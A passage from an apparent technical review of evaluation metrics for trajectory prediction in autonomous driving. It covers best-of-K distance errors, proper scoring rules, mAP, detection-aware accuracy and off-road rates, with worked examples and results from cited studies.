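Finet and colleagues recommend plotting the error against K rather than reporting one value. They also suggest matching K to the number of forecasts a planner can process, such as five. One way to draw the curve is to generate a fixed set of trajectories and calculate the expected minimum error among K of them chosen at random. If six trajectories have errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 metres, the expected minimum is 3.5 metres for one trajectory, 2.33 for two, 1.75 for three and 1 for all six. The area under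 this curve reflects the whole set, so poor trajectories worsen the model's score even when one of the six is excellent.

### Why the minimum favours spread-out forecasts

A larger K also changes which predictive distribution earns the best score. Return to the T-junction, but suppose that 90% of cars turn left. A model draws K trajectories independently, each a left turn with probability q and otherwise a right turn. It misses if the car turns left and all K samples go right, or the reverse:

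expected miss rate = 0.9 × (1 − q)^K + 0.1 × q^K

An accurate model would have q = 0.9. To find the value with the lowest miss rate, set the derivative with respect to q to zero. For K of 2 or more, this gives

(1 − q) / q = (1/9)^(1 / (K − 1))

| K | Best q | Miss rate at the true q = 0.9 | Miss rate at the best q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.4% | 5.6% |
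| 6 | 0.61 | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 1.2% | below 0.001% |

With one sample, the best strategy is to predict a left turn every time. With two, it is to use the true probabilities. With three or more, the model scores better if it exaggerates the chance of a right turn. At K = 6, the accurate model misses more than six times as often as one that gives the left turn a 61% chance instead of its true 90%. A few samples will almost certainly include a left turn already, so more left turns add very little, while each extra right turn covers cases that the model would otherwise miss.

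Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved a related result for distances. They studied the minimum-over-N loss, which counts only the error of the closest of N samples. It is essentially Social GAN's variety loss, and they trace it to a 2016 paper on generating three-dimensional shapes. They showed that the distribution with the lowest expected loss is approximately the square root of the true probability density, rescaled so that the total probability is 1. If one place is nine times as likely as another, the best-scoring model puts only about three times as many samples there. If the true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the best-scoring forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.41 metres.

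The theorem has three conditions. N must be large, the samples must be independent draws from the model, and the true density must be differentiable and confined to a limited region. The proof covers one dimension and runs as follows:

1. Divide the line into small bins. If the model gives bin b a probability of P(b), about N × P(b) samples fall into it.
2. Within a small bin the samples are spread almost evenly, so the distance from the truth to the nearest one is roughly proportional to 1 / (N × P(b)).
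3. The truth falls in bin b with probability P_true(b). The expected loss is therefore proportional to the sum of P_true(b) / (N × P(b)) over all bins.
4. Minimising this sum, while keeping the total of all P(b) at 1, gives a P(b) proportional to √P_true(b).

Thiede and Brahma note that the result extends to more dimensions if the distance to the nearest sample still falls locally as 1/N. Ordinary distance on a plane falls as 1/√N instead, because halving the distance to the nearest point takes four times as many points. Putting that rate into steps 2 to 4 gives the true density to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2, and in D dimensions the power is D / (D + 1). For a single position on a road, a ratio of nine to one would then shrink to about 4.3 to one, rather than to three to one as with the square root. All of this assumes a large N, and six trajectories is a small sample.

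The experiments mostly support the square root. For a one-dimensional bell curve and 256 samples, the power with the lowest loss was 0.5, as the theorem predicts. In ten dimensions the best power was also close to 0.5, even for small N. This surprised Thiede and Brahma, and it does not follow from the argument about distances either. The size of the distortion for whole trajectories is therefore uncertain.

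They also looked for the effect in traffic by training a network with the minimum over 100 samples on 45 minutes of recordings from a Californian motorway. If the network had learned the square root of the true distribution, squaring its output should recover the true distribution. They tried many powers, and the one that made the vehicles' actual positions most probable over the three predicted time steps together was 2.00. The evidence from pedestrians was weaker. For Social GAN in one street scene, the best powers were 2.50 and 1.63 for the first two steps. For later steps and harder scenes, raising the output to a power above 1 didn't help, probably because too many of the pedestrians' actual positions lay in areas to which the model assigned low probability.

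Thiede and Brahma conclude that the minimum should not be the only metric in a comparison, especially if only some of the models were trained on it. They recommend adding the log likelihood, which measures how much probability a model assigned to the positions that occurred.

### Scores that favour the true distribution

A proper scoring rule has its best expected value when the forecast equals the true distribution. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for the movements of wild animals, uses a proper scoring rule called the energy score because it works for positions on a plane and requires only samples from the model. The energy score, for which lower is better, is the average distance between a sample and the true position, minus half the average distance between two independent samples.

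At the original T-junction, with equal chances, a model that samples each turn half the time has a score of 20 − 10 = 10 metres. The wall has a score of 20 − 0 = 20 metres. The energy score thus separates the two models as the minimum does. When 90% of cars turn left and the two endpoints are 40 metres apart, the expected score is

40 × (0.9 − 1.8q + q²)

This is lowest at q = 0.9, the true probability. Subtracting half the distance between samples rewards variety, but too little to offset the penalty for unnecessary variety. *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) explains that when samples are spread too widely, the first term increases by more than the second term subtracts.

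The number of samples also matters less. According to *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026), the expected energy score is the same for any number of samples above one, and extra samples only make the estimate less noisy. This requires the second term to compare each sample only with the others.

The energy score is hard to apply to benchmark submissions because it needs random samples or trajectories with real probabilities. Waymo's challenge requires neither, so an energy score computed from its submissions would have little meaning.

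### Drawing a thousand samples and submitting six

The pressure to spread forecasts out comes from submitting random draws directly. A model can instead draw many more than K trajectories and choose K of them. Suppose again that 10% of cars turn right and the model knows it. Six samples contain no right turn 53% of the time, and 64 samples contain none only 0.1% of the time. By grouping the 64 samples and submitting one trajectory from each group, the model can cover both turns without exaggerating the probability of either.

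Baniodeh and colleagues use models that generate the future movements of several agents step by step, much as a language model generates text. Each run gives a different possible future, called a rollout. They reduce the rollouts to a few trajectories using two techniques. Non-maximum suppression keeps a representative trajectory and discards others close to it, while k-means clustering groups trajectories and represents each group by its average. They compare the procedure to majority voting because a future that appears in many rollouts gets more weight.

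The experiment used three models of different sizes and, for each, changed only the number of rollouts, doubling it repeatedly from 8 to 1,024. The rollouts were always reduced to six trajectories, which were scored with Waymo's metrics. The distance errors fell and mAP rose as the number of rollouts grew, although K stayed at 6 and the models received no further training.

The gains from adding rollouts diminished. More rollouts show more of the distribution a model has already learned, but they cannot correct it. An outcome that the model gives a 1% probability is absent from 8 rollouts 92% of the time, from 64 rollouts 53% of the time and from 1,024 rollouts almost never, so sampling beyond that adds little. Each model with many rollouts was competitive up to a crossover point, beyond which a larger model with fewer rollouts performed better for the same computation.

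Two results with the same K can therefore be produced from numbers of trajectories that differ by a factor of 128. The number of clusters also needs checking within a single report, because elsewhere in their study Baniodeh and colleagues reduce 64 rollouts to 12 trajectories instead of six. Those minADE values are not comparable with the ones from this experiment. To handle this problem, Xu and colleagues left out competitors that refine their trajectories after prediction. They noted that clustering would improve their own scores but increase running time.

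A car has limited time to generate trajectories. Zabolotnii and colleagues ran each pedestrian prediction model on a laptop with a limit of 0.4 seconds, the interval between new observations, and MUSE-VAE could not produce ten trajectories in that time.

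## Can a model raise its score by fitting its output to the metric?

A model can raise its score this way, sometimes by a wide margin. A predictive distribution contains far more possible futures than the K trajectories a benchmark accepts, so developers must choose which K to submit, and the best choice for one metric can be poor for another. They can also adjust the confidences, which several metrics use. In systems that detect road users themselves, which agents count towards the error also depends on the model.

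### Scores that use the confidences

minADE, minFDE and the miss rate give full credit for an accurate trajectory even if the model considered it very unlikely. Take again the car that drives straight on at 10 metres per second. Suppose the model gives forecast A, the slow one, a probability of 0.2, forecast B, which swings out and comes back, 0.1, and forecast C, the left turn, 0.7. The minADE is still 2.5 metres, although the forecast with the highest probability is 13.4 metres off on average.

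Weighted ADE multiplies each trajectory's average error by its probability p and adds up the results:

weighted ADE = p(1) × ADE(1) + p(2) × ADE(2) + … + p(K) × ADE(K)

In the example, the weighted ADE is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 13.4 = 10.2 metres, nearly all of it from the left turn. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) uses weighted ADE as its main metric and describes it as more practical than minADE.

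However, a model can achieve the best expected weighted ADE without representing different futures. *Shifts* (2021), which introduced a dataset of 600,000 driving scenes from Yandex, proves this. The expected weighted ADE of a set of trajectories is a weighted mean of their individual expected errors, and a mean can't be lower than its smallest member. A model therefore does best by giving all the probability to the path with the lowest expected error. At a T-junction, according to *Shifts*, that path goes straight ahead. In the simple version of the T-junction above, the expected final error was 20 metres at the wall and at the end of either turn. But if the cars' final positions vary within each turn, with a standard deviation of 2 metres in each direction, the expected final error is about 20.1 metres at the wall and 21.3 metres at the centre of either turn.

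The baseline results in *Shifts* show how much the choice between the minimum and the weighted average can matter. They compare two kinds of network, each an ensemble of five, with up to five trajectories per vehicle and a 5-second horizon:

| Model | minADE | Weighted ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (BC) | 0.82 m | 1.08 m |
| Deep imitative model (DIM) | 0.77 m | 1.49 m |

DIM is ahead on one metric and far behind on the other. *Shifts* says this is likely because DIM's forecasts vary more, so one of them is more often right in ambiguous scenes, but some are needlessly complicated in obvious ones.

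Argoverse 2 uses Brier-minFDE as its main metric. It adds a penalty for low confidence to the minFDE:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

Here p is the probability of the trajectory with the closest endpoint. In the example, that trajectory is B, so the score is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. If B's probability were 0.7, the score would be 1.09. *LMR* (Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for minADE with the same penalty.

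The penalty is at most 1, equivalent to an extra metre of endpoint error, even when a model is completely confident in the wrong trajectory. That is still large compared with a good minFDE on Argoverse 2, which is about 1.3 metres. A model that gives all six trajectories the same probability adds 0.69 to its score in every scenario.

The definition is ambiguous. *SHARP* (2026) and *LANet* (2025) both take p from the trajectory with the closest endpoint, but the formula in the survey by Rahmani and colleagues can also mean the smallest sum of distance and penalty. Suppose one trajectory has a probability of 0.1 and ends 1 metre from the true endpoint, while another has a probability of 0.8 and ends 1.2 metres away. The score is 1.81 under the first reading and 1.24 under the second.

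A model can slightly reduce even this penalty by overstating its confidence. The original Brier score, a proper scoring rule, also adds the squares of the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen, but Brier-minFDE omits those terms. Suppose three trajectories have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the closest. If the model reports these values, its expected penalty is 0.400. If it reports 0.61, 0.36 and 0.03 instead, the penalty falls to 0.387. This assumes that the probabilities must add up to 1, since otherwise a model could avoid the penalty by giving every trajectory a probability of 1.

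### mAP and soft mAP

Mean average precision (mAP) comes from object detection. Waymo computes it in these steps:

1. Sort the agents into eight groups by the path they actually took. One group is for agents that stayed still, two are for U-turns (to the left and to the right), and the other five range from a left turn through driving straight on to a right turn.
2. Within each group, put the forecasts for all agents in one list, with the highest confidence first.
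3. Mark a forecast as right if it is inside the window used for the miss rate. If several forecasts for one agent are inside, only the one with the highest confidence is right, and the others count as wrong.
4. Go down the list and calculate precision (the share of forecasts so far that are right) and recall (the share of agents with a right forecast so far). The average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after raising each precision value to the highest one reached at the same or greater recall.
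5. Average the results over the groups.

Soft mAP differs only in step 3, where it ignores the extra forecasts inside the window instead of counting them as wrong. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) considers this more lenient rule better suited to a task in which models are supposed to submit several hypotheses.

Suppose a second car also drives straight on, and both of the model's forecasts for it are inside the window, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. Using the 2-metre circle for simplicity, the list for the two cars is:

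| Forecast | Confidence | mAP | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, first car | 0.7 | wrong | wrong |
| Second car | 0.6 | right | right |
| Second car | 0.5 | wrong | ignored |
| A, first car | 0.2 | wrong | wrong |
| B, first car | 0.1 | right | right |

The average precision is 0.45 under the mAP rule and 0.50 under the soft rule. If B and C swapped confidences, both values would rise to 1, while the miss rate would stay at zero and the minFDE would not change.

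The grouping gives U-turns as much weight as the far larger group of cars driving straight. The list also mixes agents from different scenes, so a model must give lower confidences in scenes where it is less certain. But soft mAP depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring them all would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure whether a model is calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives a 70% probability occur about 70% of the time.

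### Crowding together or spreading out

minFDE depends on distance, while the miss rate, mAP and soft mAP depend on whether a forecast lands inside a window. Knoche and colleagues argue that the two kinds of metric pull models in opposite directions. Distance metrics reward several trajectories crowded into the likeliest outcome, because one of them will then be very close to the truth. Window metrics give nothing for being closer once a forecast is inside, so additional trajectories are more useful elsewhere.

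Suppose a car will stop somewhere on a 4-metre stretch of its lane with a probability of 0.97, every point being equally likely. With a probability of 0.03, it will stop 10 metres to the side of the middle of that stretch. A model can submit two endpoints:

| Endpoints submitted | Expected minFDE | Expected miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the lane, 1 m ahead of and 1 m behind the middle | 0.79 m | 3% |
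| One in the middle of the stretch, one at the side | 0.97 m | 0% |

The crowded pair scores better on distance but worse on misses. If the car had a 10% chance of stopping at the side, the second pair would score better on both, so the two metrics conflict mainly over outcomes that are unlikely or close to the main one.

This is consistent with the finding that the minimum favours spread-out forecasts, which concerned trajectories drawn at random and compared them with the true distribution. In this example the model places its endpoints instead of sampling them, so it is sure to cover the most likely outcome without extra draws.

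### How developers fit models to a benchmark

Models built for Argoverse 2 often output exactly six trajectories and train with a winner-takes-all loss. Like Social GAN's variety loss, it corrects only the trajectory closest to the true one. This resembles minFDE, which scores only the trajectory with the closest endpoint. According to Knoche and colleagues, training this way produces tightly clustered forecasts that do poorly on window metrics.

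Models that can generate any number of trajectories often use k-means clustering to reduce them to a small set. K-means places its centres to minimise the average squared distance to the samples, so it approximately minimises the expected squared minFDE under the model's predicted distribution.

On Waymo, where soft mAP decides the ranking, many models generate 64 candidates and thin them out with non-maximum suppression. Some use a larger suppression radius for longer trajectories, which roughly imitates how Waymo's window grows with speed. ModeSeq builds the window into its training, with a 2-metre circle for Argoverse 2 and a speed-dependent box for Waymo. HOME, a 2021 model that predicts a heatmap of endpoints, selected its endpoints with a circle of 1.8 metres instead of the official 2 metres because this lowered its miss rate.

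*PrognoseNet* (2020) used suppression for a different purpose, so that a model couldn't achieve a good minADE merely by submitting many almost identical forecasts.

Some teams train separate versions of a model for different metrics. On Waymo's test set, one version of IMPACT has a minFDE of 1.05 metres and a soft mAP of 0.443, and the other has a minFDE of 1.15 metres and a soft mAP of 0.472. Contests also encourage this kind of adjustment. *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (2021) describes a model that its developers first trained only to give the recorded trajectories a high probability. It scored poorly on ADE and FDE, so they added terms for the average and final position errors to the loss.

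### One network, two submissions

Knoche and colleagues propose training the network to learn the best predictive distribution it can, without reference to any benchmark metric, and then using a fixed procedure to choose the K trajectories that suit each metric. Because the procedure is the same for every model, a better score should reflect a better distribution.

For each agent, the procedure draws 3,000 endpoints from the predictive distribution. It treats each as a possible true endpoint and looks for the six endpoints that would score best on average.

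- For minFDE, it starts with six of the samples and moves them step by step to reduce the average distance from each of the 3,000 samples to the nearest of the six. It does this from ten different starting sets and keeps the best result.
- For soft mAP, mAP and the miss rate, it places Waymo's window around every sample and picks the sample that lies inside the most windows. It removes those windows and picks again, until it has six endpoints. The share of windows removed at each pick becomes the confidence.

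The second method is approximate because it handles one agent at a time, while mAP depends on the ranking of forecasts across the whole dataset.

The network, DONUT-NLL, is a version of DONUT, a model with leading results on Argoverse 2. It describes each agent's future as a mixture of six components, each with its own position and uncertainty at every time step. NLL stands for negative log likelihood, the training loss that replaced winner-takes-all. On Waymo's test set, leaving out entries that used lidar or extra training data, the results were:

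| Model | Soft mAP | mAP | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT-NLL, selected for windows | 0.502 | 0.499 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
| DONUT-NLL, selected for distance | 0.165 | 0.114 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |
| IMPACT, ensemble | 0.480 | 0.460 | 10.9% | 1.13 m |
| ModeSeq, ensemble | 0.474 | 0.467 | 12.0% | 1.18 m |

The same weights produced both the best and the worst soft mAP in the comparison. Anyone who saw only the second row would probably conclude that the network was bad at estimating which futures are likely.

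The fall from 0.502 to 0.165 comes more from the confidences than from the positions. ModeSeq's ensemble also missed 12.0% of agents, but its soft mAP was almost three times that of the distance selection. minFDE ignores confidences, so selecting trajectories to minimize it does not ensure that their confidences are in a sensible order.

Knoche and colleagues trained the network in three ways and scored both its own six trajectories and the selected ones, so the validation results separate the effects of training and selection. One likelihood loss gave each of the six components a single weight for the whole trajectory, while the other let the weights change at every time step.

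| Training | minFDE, own trajectories | minFDE, selected | Soft mAP, own trajectories | Soft mAP, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 1.052 m | 1.082 m | 0.343 | 0.476 |
| Likelihood, fixed weights | 1.087 m | 1.037 m | 0.340 | 0.492 |
| Likelihood, changing weights | 1.224 m | 1.020 m | 0.360 | 0.508 |

The third network is clearly the worst when judged by the minFDE of its own trajectories, but it is the best after selection. A team that compared training methods in the usual way, before selection, would have discarded it.

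Selection also accounts for most of the improvement in soft mAP. It raised the winner-takes-all network's score from 0.343 to 0.476 without retraining, and the better training objective added only another 0.032. A gap of 0.03 between two leaderboard entries could therefore easily come from how their developers picked six trajectories.

### What the selection reveals about calibration

The procedure finds good endpoints only if the predictive distribution is realistic, because it optimises the expected score under that distribution. This explains why the winner-takes-all network's minFDE became slightly worse after selection. Although its six trajectories were good, the predicted uncertainty around them was unrealistic. In one scene, driving straight on and turning right were much more likely than turning left. The network placed all six components on the two more likely paths and made them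 very wide to allow for the left turn, instead of giving the left turn its own narrow component.

Knoche and colleagues found a larger failure in QCNet, a model designed for Argoverse 2. In one training variant, selecting for distance raised its minFDE from 1.34 to 2.96 metres. They attribute this to the shape of QCNet's distributions, each of which is aligned with the agent's last observed heading. That heading is wrong once the agent has gone round a bend, so the network compensates by learning wide, nearly circular distributions. The selection then scatters the endpoints across areas where cars seldom go. QCNet's mAP still improved, because most of the probability remained near the centre of each component.

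A third model, MTR, improved on every metric, and its minFDE fell from 1.24 to 1.06 metres. The procedure therefore works with other networks, and a worse score after selection is a useful sign of poor calibration. An improvement is weaker evidence of good calibration, because it shows that the distribution contained better endpoints than the model's usual output, but not that its probabilities are correct.

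Knoche and colleagues acknowledge that their full results cover only Waymo, and that in preliminary experiments on Argoverse 2 the loss with changing weights tended to overfit. Selection takes about 0.03 seconds per scene for windows and 0.26 seconds for distance, which they accept because they designed the method for evaluation, not for use in a car. The method also doesn't cover minADE, because that would require samples of complete trajectories and many current models provide only a separate distribution for each time step.

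The most serious limitation is that the selected trajectories aren't continuous. The procedure chooses endpoints separately at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, then joins those with the same rank and leaves the times between them undefined. One submitted "trajectory" could therefore be on the left-turn path at 3 seconds and on the right-turn path at 8. Waymo's endpoint metrics don't penalise this, so a set of forecasts that no vehicle could follow can get the best score. A planner would need trajectories selected differently from the same distribution.

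### Leaving out the difficult agents

Most benchmarks supply the agents' tracks, so every model is scored on the same agents. A system that works directly from camera images or lidar must first detect the agents. The evaluation then matches detections to real agents and computes the displacement error only for the matches. The average therefore leaves out both real cars that the system missed and detected cars that don't exist.

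If minADE is averaged only over the cars a system detects, the system can improve its score by detecting fewer of them. Suppose there are ten cars, six nearby and four far away or partly hidden. One system detects only the six nearby cars and has a minADE of 0.5 metres. Another detects all ten, with average errors of 0.5 metres for the nearby cars and 1.5 metres for the others. Its minADE is 0.9 metres, so it appears much worse.

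*ViP3D* (2022), which describes a system that predicts trajectories from camera video, introduced end-to-end prediction accuracy (EPA) to deal with this problem. Some later papers call it end-to-end perception accuracy. It matches each detection to a real agent no more than 2 metres away, and counts a hit if the agent's minFDE is also within 2 metres. Then

EPA = (hits − 0.5 × phantoms) / number of real agents

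The result is averaged over agent types. If every forecast in the example ends within 2 metres of the truth, the first system has an EPA of 0.6 and the second an EPA of 1. Four phantoms would lower the second system's score to 0.8 without changing its minADE.

The two metrics disagree in practice. Shen, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Merge*, compared several systems on nuScenes, including their own, DMAD, which they built on an earlier system called UniAD. For cars, the results were:

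| System | EPA (higher is better) | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.495 | 0.69 m |
| DMAD | 0.535 | 0.72 m |
| SparseDrive | 0.487 | 0.63 m |
| GenAD | 0.588 | 0.84 m |

GenAD ranks first on EPA and last on minADE, while SparseDrive's ranking is the reverse. DMAD improved on UniAD's EPA by 8% but had a slightly worse minADE. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra cars DMAD detects are mostly distant or hidden ones, whose short histories and inaccurate positions make them harder to predict. They didn't test this by scoring both systems on the same cars, but they point to a similar pattern in UniAD, whose large version has a better EPA and a worse minADE than its base version.

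EPA subtracts half as much for a phantom as it adds for a hit, so a model can raise its expected score by reporting a doubtful detection whenever the chance of a hit is more than half the chance of a phantom. With a 40% chance of a hit and a 60% chance of a phantom, the expected gain is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, even though the car probably doesn't exist. EPA also combines missed agents, phantoms and inaccurate forecasts in one number, so it helps to report the phantoms separately. *Li-ViP3D++* (Halinkovic, Masarykova and colleagues, 2026) does this, reporting a false-positive ratio of 0.069 alongside an EPA of 0.505.

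### Why not score the whole distribution?

A benchmark could avoid most of these adjustments by scoring the predictive distribution itself with a proper scoring rule, which rewards reporting the true probabilities. The usual choice is the negative log likelihood, or NLL:

NLL = −ln(probability or probability density that the model gave to what happened)

At the T-junction where 90% of cars turn left, a model that gives the left turn a probability of 0.9 has an expected NLL of 0.33. A model that gives it 0.61, the value with the lowest miss rate for six random samples, has a worse expected NLL of 0.54. Spreading the forecasts therefore doesn't improve the NLL, and the number of trajectories doesn't affect it.

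*PhaseShift* (2026), a study of traffic at signalised intersections, reports NLL alongside minADE and minFDE. It calls the best-of-six rule an "oracle advantage", because a model with a single fixed forecast can't benefit from it.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on the unit of distance, because positions are continuous and the likelihood is therefore a density. Measuring the same forecast in centimetres instead of metres raises the NLL of each two-dimensional position by about 9.2, so *DiPA* (2022) recommends stating the units. It also warns that NLL has no lower limit, so a few cases can dominate the average. If a model is almost certain about the exact position of a parked car, and is right, that case can score as low as −710 in ordinary computer arithmetic, which would lower the average over 1,000 cases by 0.71. *DiPA* suggests capping the density, because such extreme precision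 has no practical use in predicting vehicles.

Comparing likelihoods across different kinds of model is even harder. Some models only output a fixed set of trajectories and assign no density to the positions between them. The models of Baniodeh and colleagues choose each movement from a finite list, so their likelihood is the probability of a list entry rather than a density per square metre. All of these models can produce six trajectories, which is a practical reason to keep using that format in benchmarks. The submissions are also small and easy to check, and a planner can process only a limited number of possible futures.

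Likelihood and distance errors often improve together. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained larger versions of one architecture with more computation, minADE and weighted ADE fell along with the likelihood loss. But in the DONUT experiments, where the training objective changed and the network stayed nearly the same, training for likelihood worsened the minFDE of the network's own trajectories. Improvement on one measure therefore predicts improvement on the other fairly well within a family of similar models, but less well between models with different objectives.

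Log likelihood also doesn't account for which errors matter for driving. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives the example of two pedestrians, one walking ahead of the ego vehicle and one behind it. If they move independently, their joint NLL is the sum of their individual NLLs. A poor forecast for the pedestrian behind therefore raises the total as much as an equally poor one for the pedestrian ahead, whose path the vehicle is far more likely to cross.

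## How is leaving the road measured, and what does it reveal?

In the earlier example with three forecasts, forecast B ends only 1 metre from the car's true final position but swings 4 metres to the right on the way. That swing is an odd but possible manoeuvre if there is another lane on that side, but if there is a pavement, the car would have to mount the kerb to follow the forecast.

The drivable area is the part of the map where vehicles may drive. Drivable area compliance (DAC) is the counterpart of the off-road rate, the share of forecasts that stay inside this area:

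DAC = (n − m) / n

Here n is the number of predicted trajectories and m is the number that go off the road.

### Where does the road end?

Benchmarks define the road boundary differently. *nuReasoning* (2026), a planning benchmark for unusual driving situations, merges the lanes, intersections and larger road sections on its map into one area and extends it by 0.5 metres. It skips any moment when the car is completely outside the mapped region. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces the KITScenes dataset, leaves out most bicycle lanes and emergency lanes, so a car that briefly enters one of these excluded lanes counts as having left the permitted area. *Waymax* (2023), which describes a simulator built on the Waymo data, uses directed road edges instead of an area and counts a vehicle as on the road if it is to the left of the edge.

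The simplest test checks only the vehicle's centre. A stricter one checks its whole outline, usually through the four corners, which requires the vehicle's size and heading. Suppose the kerb in the example is 3.5 metres to the right of the car's starting line, at y = −3.5, and the car is 2 metres wide and parallel to the road. After 1 second, forecast B puts the centre at y = −3, still on the road, but the car's right side is at y = −4, half a metre over the kerb.

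The car's outline matters most in turns. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) inspected 56 failures of their driving models in Waymax. In 14% of these failures, the car was close to the road edge and turned away from it so sharply that its rear end hit the edge. Testing only the car's centre point would probably miss most of these cases.

Human drivers sometimes put a wheel over the kerb, and some benchmarks tolerate small violations. The planning benchmark nuPlan measures how far the corners of the ego vehicle get from the drivable area, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), and *CCIL* (2023) gives the limit as 0.3 metres. *Challenger* (2025), which generates dangerous traffic situations, separates severe violations, where the vehicle's centre is outside the drivable area, from mild ones, where only a corner is. Under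 this rule, B commits a mild violation after 1 second and severe ones after 2 and 3 seconds.

*CCIL* had no drivable area to test against in the Lyft dataset, so it counts a car there as "off-road" when it is more than 2 metres to the side of the human driver's path. This measures distance from that path rather than whether the car left the road. In the example, it would flag forecast C, a legal left turn into a side street, as well as forecast B.

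### One set of forecasts, several off-road rates

Even with an agreed boundary, the rate depends on what the benchmark counts. The three forecasts in the example have four positions each, and only B leaves the road:

| What counts | Off-road | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, tested by centre | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Positions, tested by outline | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Trajectories | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Only the most confident trajectory (C) | 0 of 1 | 0% |
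| Scenes in which any trajectory leaves the road | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Off-road metrics count different things, and most are easy to confuse in a results table. Rahmani and colleagues define the off-road rate as the share of predicted positions outside the drivable area, whereas DAC counts trajectories. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports the percentage of agents per scenario that left the road or touched its edge at any time. *FeaXDrive* (2026) and *V-Max* (2025) test one driven or planned path per scene and count the whole scene as a violation if that path leaves the road at any moment. *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (2025) samples several trajectories and reports a "minimum offroad rate". If that means taking the best sample, as in minADE, the example scores 0% because A and C stay on the road.

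The off-road rate depends on whether it is calculated over positions, trajectories or scenes, and the differences grow with the number of agents and time steps. Suppose ten scenes contain ten agents each, every trajectory has 80 positions, and one agent spends eight of them on the sidewalk. The off-road rate is 0.1% of positions, 1% of trajectories or 10% of scenes.

Published off-road rates can be hard to compare, even for the same method and dataset. For STRIVE, a method that alters traffic scenes to provoke collisions, *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% on nuScenes, averaged over horizons of 8 to 10 seconds, while *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.8% at 8 seconds. The *CCFM* formula counts scenarios, whereas the *CounterScene* formula counts single positions by their centre point, although that paper's main text describes the rate as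 a share of trajectories. The simulations also differ, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap.

An off-road rate counted per scenario also rises with the horizon, because a vehicle has more chances to leave the road during a longer drive. When Li and colleagues extended their nuScenes simulations from 8 to 20 seconds, the off-road rate of their own method rose from 5.4% to 11.4%.

### What does the map test add to distance?

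The off-road test doesn't need the recorded future, so it can cover all K trajectories, including those that don't count toward minADE and minFDE. In the example, B determines minFDE because its endpoint is the most accurate, but its path leaves the road, which lowers DAC to 0.67.

In *Waymax*, two models had similar average distances from the human driver's path in simulation but very different off-road rates. One was Wayformer, a prediction model adapted to drive by repeatedly following its most likely forecast. The other learned to imitate human drivers' steering and acceleration directly. Wayformer averaged 2.38 metres from the human driver's path and left the road in 7.89% of episodes. The imitation model averaged 2.26 metres and left the road in 1.11%.

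On ordinary prediction benchmarks, however, the off-road test separates models poorly because nearly all forecasts pass. Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2023), in *CRITERIA*, compared five models on the validation data of the first Argoverse dataset:

| Model | minFDE | DAC, all scenes | DAC, hard turns | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | 0.96 m | 0.9919 | 0.9655 | 0.812 |
| LaneGCN | 1.08 m | 0.9917 | 0.9662 | 0.830 |
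| FTGN | 1.08 m | 0.9908 | 0.9552 | 0.816 |
| MMTransformer | 1.08 m | 0.9902 | 0.9729 | 0.821 |
| TNT | 1.73 m | 0.9906 | 0.9634 | 0.861 |

Over all scenes, the five models' forecasts leave the road 0.8% to 1.0% of the time. TNT's minFDE is 80% higher than HiVT's, but their drivable area compliance (DAC) scores differ by only 0.0013. On the hard turns, 1,124 scenes with long trajectories and large average endpoint errors across the five models, the off-road share rises to between 2.7% and 4.5%, and MMTransformer moves from last place to first. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a DAC of 0.99 unless the difficult scenes are reported separately.

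### On the road but in the wrong lane

A forecast that drives into oncoming traffic has perfect drivable area compliance, since the oncoming lane is part of the road. Chen and colleagues therefore propose the Admissibility Triad Test (ATT), the last column of the table. A forecast passes only if it meets three conditions:

- Every position is inside the drivable area.
- Its direction at the end is less than 90 degrees from that of the lane.
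- Its acceleration along the path is between −2 and 1.47 metres per second squared, the range the test allows for normal driving.

TNT, the least accurate model, ranks first on ATT, and HiVT, the most accurate, ranks last. Chen and colleagues attribute TNT's result to its design, which chooses endpoints from lane centrelines.

The reversal depends heavily on the weighting. The overall ATT gives difficult scenes more weight. In all four categories of easy scenes, HiVT has the highest ATT and TNT the lowest. If every scene counts equally, the ATT calculated from the published category results is about 0.925 for HiVT, the highest, and about 0.909 for TNT, the lowest. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that TNT's forecasts are more admissible in most kinds of hard scene.

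The separate pass rates for the three conditions are hard to reconcile with the ATT figures. HiVT passes the direction test in only 55% of cases in that breakdown, yet its ATT is at least 71% in every category. A forecast that passes all three tests must also pass the direction test, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same data scored the same way.

Schmidt and colleagues address the lane problem by changing the miss rate instead. Their lane miss rate (LMR) measures distance along the lanes:

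1. Match the true endpoint to a lane, using its distance from the lane's centreline and the vehicle's direction of travel.
2. Match each predicted endpoint in the same way. If several overlapping lanes fit about equally well, keep all of them.
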